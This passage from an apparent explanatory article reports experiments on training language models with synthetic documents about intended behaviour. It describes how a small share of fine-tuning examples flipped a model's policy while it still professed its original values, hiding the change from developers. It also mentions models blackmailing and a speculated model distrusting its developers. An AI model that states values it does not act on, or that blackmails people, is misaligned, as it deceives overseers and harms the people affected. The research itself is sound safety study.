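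When the policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew against the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

The result is less lopsided than it looks, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both policies. All the fine-tuning data that could distinguish the policies therefore favoured the cheapest crew, whereas real post-training data would often contain evidence on both sides. Even so, the effect of the documents still weakened when the researchers included equal numbers of examples for each policy.

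The documents also had only a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about them. With a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This limitation is serious because developers hope to use such documents for situations they cannot demonstrate in advance.

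*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different objection. It speculates that the documents might work at first, but that a capable model could later recognize them as fabricated and come to distrust its developers. A reply in the LessWrong discussion proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites a 2025 study in which such documents had about the same effect whether or not they seemed reliable. Anthropic's stories were clearly fictional and still reduced blackmail, so the method does not seem to depend on deceiving the model. None of these experiments tested whether a model that recognized the documents' purpose would resent it.
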